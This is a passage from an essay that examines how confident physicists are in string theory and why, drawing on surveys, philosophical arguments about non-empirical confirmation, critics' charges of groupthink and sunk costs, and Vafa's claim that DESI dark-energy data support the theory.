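van Dongen thinks Copernicus is a better comparison. He put the Sun at the centre in 1543, and nobody could properly test the idea until Galileo saw the phases of Venus through a telescope in 1610. A rule that science must be testable at once would have excluded Copernicus for 67 years. In 1543 nobody could have foreseen the telescope either, so an unexpected instrument or observation might yet reach string theory. But this example can only show that an untestable theory may be worth keeping. It cannot show that people in 1580 should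 have been confident in it, and many ideas that were untestable for decades turned out to be false.

van Dongen also doubts that formulas like Dawid's can settle such questions. He follows Thomas Kuhn, who thought that scientists choose between theories much as people weigh moral values, and that those who share the outlook of a theory's inventor are more likely to support it. This is a fair warning about the numbers in the worked example, which nobody measured. They are useful mainly for locating the disagreement, in this case over how many rivals exist and how hard people have looked for them.

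### Believing and pursuing

The philosopher Cabrera thinks that both Dawid and the critics have confused the question of whether scientists are justified in believing a theory with the question of whether it is worth working on. He thinks Dawid's three arguments answer the second question. If nobody has found an alternative, and the theory has unexpectedly solved other problems, physicists have good reason to develop it further. Doing so for these reasons doesn't require a new scientific method, and it isn't grounds for suspecting that string theorists have abandoned the old one.

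Dawid had considered and rejected this view. He accepts that physicists can choose a topic for practical reasons, such as job prospects or the ease of developing an existing theory. But he thinks that a strong commitment to one theory makes sense only if the theory is likely to be viable. He also argues that probability matters for its own sake in a subject that exists to gain knowledge. For example, it is worth knowing that a comet impact probably killed the dinosaurs, even if nobody ever proves it.

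Cabrera's distinction fits the weaker results in the table. A theory with a credence of 0.27 can easily deserve more work, especially if each of its competitors has a lower credence. But Dawid is right that some physicists want to know more than which theory to work on. For them the difference between 0.27 and 0.77 matters a lot, and to judge which figure is closer to the right credence, they would have to find out how many people have seriously looked for alternatives.

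## String theory: how certain physicists are, and why

The physicist Niayesh Afshordi and his colleagues have twice asked physicists which theory of quantum gravity they favour. Both times, string theory came first among the named theories, with about a fifth of the answers. But respondents did not have to say how confident they were, so we cannot tell from these surveys whether physicists' credence in string theory is closer to 0.27 or 0.77.

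### What physicists chose

Chen, Halper and Afshordi (2025) ran the first survey at a conference on black holes in August 2024 and reported it in *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics*. Of the 151 listed participants, 85 returned the questionnaire. Afshordi, Halper and colleagues (2026), in *Big Mysteries Survey*, reported a larger survey, which ran online in *Physics Magazine* in the summer of 2025 and drew 1,675 responses. Both surveys included a question on which theory is the best candidate for a theory of quantum gravity.

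| Best candidate | Copenhagen, 2024 | *Physics Magazine*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| String theory | 21% | 18.9% |
| Loop quantum gravity | 6% | 12.7% |
| Asymptotic safety | 8% | 5.3% |
| Other listed quantum theories | 5% | 5.1% |
| Gravity is not quantum | 9% | 17.7% |
| Something else | 27% | 11.5% |
| No opinion | 24% | 28.7% |

The 21% in Copenhagen was 16 of the 78 people who gave a single answer. In the larger survey, "no opinion" was the most common answer, and slightly more people chose string theory than said gravity is not quantum.

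People chose whether to take part, which matters a great deal for the Copenhagen figure. String theory's share of the 151 participants would have been 59% if everyone whose answer is missing had favoured it, and 11% if none had. The online survey is larger but no more representative, because nobody knows how many physicists saw the invitation and ignored it.

The wording of the question is a bigger problem. A physicist who gives string theory a credence of 0.95 could reasonably answer "string theory", but so could one who gives it 0.10, gives each rival less, and suspects that nobody has thought of the right theory yet.

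In 2025 the journal *Nature* did ask researchers how confident they were, in a poll on interpretations of quantum mechanics. These are rival accounts of what the theory's mathematics implies about reality, and they predict broadly the same results, so they are at least as hard to test as string theory. According to Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, the journal emailed more than 15,000 researchers and received over 1,100 responses. The largest group, 36%, favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, which physics courses often teach. But only 24% of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct. The others considered it adequate, or a useful tool in some circumstances.

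If the people who chose string theory in the *Physics Magazine* survey were as cautious as physicists who favour the Copenhagen interpretation, fewer than 5% of its respondents would think that string theory is correct. The real proportion may well differ, because many physicists use the Copenhagen interpretation by default and nobody uses string theory that way. But the poll shows that many people can favour a theory without believing it is correct.

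In the survey by Afshordi and colleagues, 172 of the 315 people who chose string theory (55%) also thought that the information in whatever falls into a black hole survives in the faint radiation that black holes should emit, compared with about a quarter of the other respondents. The two views support each other, so holding both is not a sign of bias. However, by Festinger's account, that mutual support would make either view harder to give up.

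### What string theorists say in public

In Gizmodo's November 2025 article *What Ever Happened to String Theory?*, John Schwarz, who helped found the theory, said that a large portion of theoretical particle physicists are now convinced that "we are on the right track" to the correct unified theory. He gave no figures, and his claim can't be checked against the two surveys because neither reported particle theorists' answers separately.

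Hirosi Ooguri of Caltech called string theory the only promising candidate for unification. He estimated that unifying quantum mechanics with general relativity is 25 times as hard as unifying it with special relativity, which took 50 years to produce a working model and another 40 to confirm it. On that scale, string theorists would need 1,250 years to build a realistic model and 1,000 more to verify it. He doubted that it would take so long. He also said he would accept the result if experiments rejected the theory, which is the right attitude but an easy one to hold if the experiments are centuries away.

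Thomas Van Riet of Leuven University said that string theory's alternatives "cannot compete at all" and that the demand for mathematical consistency makes the search for theories "almost converge uniquely towards strings". But he said that string theory might be only a toy model, a simplified theory that physicists study for what it teaches them, and that "even that is great". He seems very sure that string theory is the best available theory of quantum gravity, but much less sure that it describes our universe.

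The physicists behind the uniqueness results who called themselves agnostic about string theory came to the subject decades after Schwarz. If confidence grows with years invested, founders should be surer than newcomers, and these few statements fit that pattern. But journalists chose whom to quote, and a founder who had lost faith in the theory might be less likely to answer questions about it. Ooguri, Schwarz and Van Riet were also speaking to the public, so their confident tone may not reflect their private beliefs.

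### Groupthink, hype and sunk costs

In *The Trouble with Physics* (2006), the physicist Lee Smolin argued that string theorists showed signs of groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to reach agreement by suppressing doubts. He described them as very self-confident, unusually uniform in their opinions, sharply aware of who belonged to their community, and inclined to interpret evidence optimistically.

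A community that had found the right theory might look much the same from outside, with members who were confident, mostly agreed, and lost patience with rivals. Habitual optimism about evidence is the most telling sign on Smolin's list, because people who reason well should not have it even if their theory is true. It is also the hardest to establish without asking people what they expected before the evidence came in.

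Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who studied solids, wrote for Edge that string theory is so highly developed that keeping up with it is a full-time job, and that bright young theorists therefore do not explore other approaches. If he was right, even an honest and open-minded theorist could spend a career on string theory without learning enough about any rival to compare the two fairly.

Woit's main complaint is hype. In the post *Will We Ever Prove String Theory?*, he answers "No" and lists claims by Cumrun Vafa, a string theorist at Harvard. In 2009 the university's newspaper reported that Vafa had briefed scientists at the LHC on string theory's predictions. The collider confirmed none of them. Woit writes that most people take a prediction to be something a theory strongly implies, so a failed prediction means something is wrong with the theory. He says that Vafa's predictions have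 no such consequences and only let string theorists answer critics who say the theory predicts nothing.

Van Riet partly agrees. He thinks string theory lost popularity because people who wrote grant proposals and explained science to the public twenty years ago "promised the heavens". But hype would explain unwarranted certainty among physicists only if the people who exaggerated misled their colleagues or came to believe their own claims, which the essay experiments suggest may happen to a small degree.

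Hossenfelder makes the most explicitly psychological claim. She had already called string theory a case of the sunk cost fallacy, and in a 2016 post on Backreaction she added wishful thinking, a preference for the status quo, and communal reinforcement, in which people grow surer of an idea by hearing their colleagues repeat it. She described the theory's history as a cynical outsider might see it, as a series of repairs that hid the extra dimensions, hid the partner particles and made room for a positive cosmological constant. She wrote that string theorists "became more convinced of their ideas" with each repair, while the repairs increasingly persuaded her that they were building a mathematical toy.

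If she is right about that rise in confidence, it would be strong evidence against the string theorists, because having to repair a theory should lower confidence in it. But their confidence could also have risen because of discoveries made over the same period. In 1984 they found that the theory's anomalies cancel, and in 1996 they counted the microscopic states of a black hole. To know why their confidence rose, someone would have had to ask them at the time.

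Hossenfelder can't say how large the effect of bias is, but she thinks she knows its direction. She compares string theory to diesel in Germany. She doesn't know what diesel's market price would be, but she knows it sells for less because the government subsidises it. She argues that string theory must likewise have too many researchers, because it benefits from known human biases.

The comparison works only if all the distortions push the same way. *Unstrung* reports that the Nobel laureate Sheldon Glashow likened string theory to medieval theology and campaigned, unsuccessfully, to keep string theorists out of his department at Harvard. Prejudice like this pushes the other way, and nobody has measured which is stronger. Hossenfelder's conclusion was milder than her argument. On some days she thought that biases made little difference, on others that physicists had wasted thirty years, and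 "most days I have to admit I just don't know".

### Replies from inside the field

Some string theorists deny that social pressure matters. Hossenfelder disagrees, though neither she nor they had data. According to her, Joseph Polchinski considered the possibility and decided it wasn't relevant, and David Gross said that funding doesn't influence theoretical physicists' choice of field. She answered that this is easy for a Nobel laureate to say. Joseph Conlon pointed out that a panel with only one string theorist had approved one of his grants. She replied that outsiders may be more biased than specialists, because they rely on paper and citation counts, which favor large fields.

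Other physicists say that critics misunderstand what string theorists do. *Quantum Apologetics and Quantum Theology* (2026), by a former particle theorist who writes the blog 4gravitons, compares string theorists to religious believers. Few try to prove string theory, as in apologetics, or work out its consequences for people who already accept it, as in theology. Most do something closer to pastoral care, using ideas and mathematical tools from string theory to solve general problems about the theories used in particle physics. Most of this work would still be useful if string theory turned out to be false.

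In Quanta Magazine (2016), the mathematical physicist Chris Beem said that "nobody knows whether to say they're a string theorist anymore". Robbert Dijkgraaf said that physicists who study materials or cosmology would go on using the theory's mathematics even if every string theory group closed. The physicist Matt Strassler writes that he sometimes uses string theory and would use any other tool that helped.

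If this is typical, fewer physicists have their identity invested in string theory than its critics suppose. A physicist whose results would still hold if string theory failed loses little self-respect by doubting it, and so has little reason to defend it.

But someone protecting a theory might also call the work fruitful, since coming to value the mathematics is one of Festinger's ways of reducing dissonance. Timing would help to show who is doing this, because people who took up string theory for its mathematics were never disappointed, while those who began to praise the mathematics only after the hopes faded may have been consoling themselves. Even consolation need not produce unwarranted certainty, since a physicist can take pride in the mathematics and still think the theory is probably wrong.

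Critics of string theory have attachments too, to theories they helped to develop. Smolin, like Rovelli, helped to create loop quantum gravity. Woit is developing his own approach to unification, based on twistors, geometric objects that can be used to describe spacetime. When a reader asked him about alternatives to string theory, he replied that "the more I look at this the more I'm convinced" that his approach is very promising. His confidence grew while he worked on an idea no experiment had tested, and critics say the same of string theorists. He claimed only that the approach is promising, and his calculations may justify that, but string theorists can defend their confidence in the same way.

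Hossenfelder is a different case, because she wrote in 2016 that no existing approach to quantum gravity convinced her. But she has criticised the field for many years, and a critic's reputation can depend on a theory's failure as much as a theorist's can on its success. The critics' interests do not weaken their arguments, but a study of motivated reasoning that included only string theorists would be incomplete.

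### Vafa's claim about dark energy

String theorists rarely get evidence from experiments, but since 2024 some have claimed that astronomical observations support the theory. The claim concerns dark energy, which accelerates the expansion of the universe. In the standard model of cosmology, dark energy's density never changes.

In 2018 Vafa and several colleagues proposed that string theory does not allow this. Quanta Magazine's *Dark Energy May Be Incompatible With String Theory* (2018) called the paper controversial and explained that in all the simple, viable universes physicists had built from string theory, dark energy was either thinning out or had a stable negative density. Vafa's group conjectured that the same holds for every universe the theory allows. If V is the density of dark energy and φ is a field that fills space and slowly changes, the conjecture requires

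|change in V per unit of φ| > c₁ × V

where c₁ is a positive number of about 1 in the natural units of quantum gravity. Dark energy could not then stay constant, because V would always have a slope. Timm Wrase soon objected that the field of the Higgs boson implies a peak, where the slope is zero. According to Gizmodo, Vafa agreed to refinements of the conjecture, and its present form makes an exception for places where V curves downward steeply enough, as it does at a peak.

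The conjecture was a risk for Vafa. Scientific American's *String Theory May Create Far Fewer Universes Than Thought* reported that all the evidence so far supported constant dark energy, but Vafa said that changing dark energy was more natural in string theory and that astronomers could measure the change.

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, produced data in 2024 and 2025 suggesting that dark energy may be weakening. Vafa told Physics Magazine that the results "align remarkably well" with the proposal. In Gizmodo he went further, saying that astronomical observations and laboratory experiments both seemed to be on their way to "confirming string theory predictions".

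Bedroya, Obied and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Dark Sector and the Dark Dimension Scenario*, set out the model he had in mind, which develops a proposal from 2019. One of the hidden dimensions is much larger than the rest, about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and dark matter consists of gravitons moving in it. When the size of this dimension changes, the density of dark energy and the mass of the dark matter particles change too:

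V = V₀ e^(−cφ) and m = m₀ e^(−c′φ)

The numbers c and c′ set how steeply the dark energy and the dark matter change. Because the dark matter also changes, the model can explain something a simple field could not, which is why the data seem to show dark energy growing denser at some times.

In *The Full-Shape Analysis of the Fading Dark Sector Model*, Obied, Vafa and Wu (2026) added data on how galaxies cluster and found that their model fits better than the standard one by 4.1 standard deviations. If the standard model were right, chance would produce an improvement that large about once in 24,000 tries. Without supernova data, the improvement is 3.4 standard deviations, or about once in 1,500 tries. Both calculations assume that the measurements have no hidden errors. Their model also fits slightly better than the usual description of changing dark energy, which has the same number of adjustable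 parameters. The data are about seven times as probable under the best version of their model as under the best version of the usual one. They were testing their own proposal, but they used DESI's public data and checked that their method reproduces DESI's published results for the standard model.

Their fitted values only partly match what string theory led them to expect. In the extreme conditions where physicists can calculate reliably, Bedroya and colleagues expect c to be at least 1.41 in size and c′ to lie between 0.71 and 1.22. For our universe, which is not in those conditions, they expect a weaker limit on c of about 0.82. The fitted size of c, 0.8 ± 0.2, agrees well with that limit, but the fitted c′ is 0.05, about a fourteenth of the lowest value in the expected range. Bedroya and colleagues suggest that other hidden dimensions may shrink while the large one grows, which could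 reduce the slope. This assumption is reasonable, but relying on it means that string theory did not predict the fitted c′. Obied and colleagues describe both values as being of order one, "as predicted", which overstates the agreement because 0.05 is far below one.

A good fit may be only limited evidence for string theory, because other physicists explain the same data without it. Afshordi (2026), in *Does the Universe Run on a Different G?*, proposes that gravity is slightly weaker across the whole universe than it is nearby, which takes one new parameter instead of two. String theory also supports more than one explanation. Live Science's *Scientists claim to find first observational evidence supporting string theory* describes a different model, in which spacetime itself behaves in a quantum way. Its proponents also count the DESI data as evidence for string theory.

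String theory could also have survived if dark energy had turned out to be constant. Bedroya and colleagues discuss a second conjecture, which allows dark energy to stay constant for a limited time. They write that the DESI data "clearly" favour changing dark energy.

Evidence that dark energy is changing gives string theorists some reason for more confidence, but falls well short of confirming the theory. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that string theory, if true, requires dark energy to change. Suppose also that, without such a requirement, dark energy has a 0.2 chance of changing, whether or not string theory is true. The probability of changing dark energy is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.44, if string theory is true, and 0.2 if it is false. Someone who starts with a credence of 0.26 in string theory should raise it to 0.44 if dark energy certainly changes, and lower it to 0.20 if it is certainly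 constant. If the present data make change 60% likely, the credence should be about 0.34. String theorists should also be prepared to lose some of that added confidence if the signal disappears.

Woit would add that Vafa has made predictions before. If a theorist makes five predictions from loosely related scenarios, each with a 20% chance of coming true by luck, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. Someone judging the dark energy claim should therefore count the failed LHC predictions too. Rocky Kolb, a cosmologist at the University of Chicago, told *Physics Magazine* that the idea of dark energy changing over time had become much more believable, but that there was "no compelling theoretical reason" for it, so he evidently did not regard Vafa's conjecture as one.

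Physicists in general seem to have responded to the data. In the Copenhagen survey, before the strongest DESI results, 38% thought a cosmological constant was the most likely cause of the accelerating expansion and 16% chose a field that varies over time. In the *Physics Magazine* survey, the figures were 24% and 26%. Different people answered the two surveys, so some of the shift may come from differences between the samples. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* reported that the final results of another galaxy survey do not quite fit the standard model either.

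Vafa's claim will also face a laboratory test. If one hidden dimension is large enough, gravity between objects closer than its size should grow with the inverse cube of their distance instead of the inverse square. In the interview that Woit quotes, Vafa said that experimenters had tested gravity down to about 30 thousandths of a millimetre and hoped to reach 10. He told Gizmodo that the picture should be clearer within 5 to 10 years. But Bedroya and colleagues allow the dimension to be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 thousandths of a millimetre, so a null result at 10 would hardly count against it. If Vafa's group said now how far its confidence would fall after a null result at 10, at 1 and at 0.1, later readers could check whether its confidence fell that far.

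### What a study of string theorists would need

Neither survey measured cognitive dissonance or how invested physicists' identities are in the theory, and in the posts quoted here Woit and Hossenfelder cite no study that did. Their psychological explanation of string theorists' confidence may be right, but it is based on general findings about people and on impressions of the field.

Researchers could begin with the anonymous responses that Afshordi and colleagues released, which include some facts about each person's background. They could check whether string theory is more popular among physicists with longer careers. This would be a weak test, because older physicists also studied at a time when string theory was more fashionable.

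A proper study would need these things:

- **Separate credences.** Physicists would give separate probabilities that string theory describes our universe, that it is the best available candidate, and that its mathematics will be useful. Van Riet's answers suggest that these could differ widely.
- **A measure of investment.** Years of work and the share of a person's papers that depend on the theory being true would be better than McDiarmid's single question about which result people would prefer. Researchers should also ask how much a person's self-image depends on the theory.
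- **A comparison group.** The many string theorists who moved to other problems have similar training and less to lose. But some of them may have left because they had already stopped believing, so, as with self-selection, researchers would have to begin with students who have not yet chosen a topic.
- **News.** The next DESI results and the laboratory tests of gravity have approximate dates. Physicists could say beforehand how likely each result is if string theory is true and if it is false. Bayes' rule would then give the credence each of them should reach by their own standards.
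- **A test of discomfort.** Before judging unwelcome news, half of the participants could write about an unrelated success. In Kunda's review, restoring people's self-image in this way removed the attitude change. If it also made string theorists less critical of bad news, that would point to a threatened self-image and not merely to strong priors.

The study should also include people who work on loop quantum gravity, twistors and other rivals, and give them the same questions.

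The size of the field limits what such a study could find. Schwarz says that the annual string theory conferences draw several hundred people. If 300 took part, half with a large stake in the theory and half with a small one, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. That is a gap of 8 percentage points if credences have a standard deviation of 25 points. Detecting a gap of 4 points, about what McDiarmid found between psychologists with strong preferences and those with none, would take about 600 people in each group.
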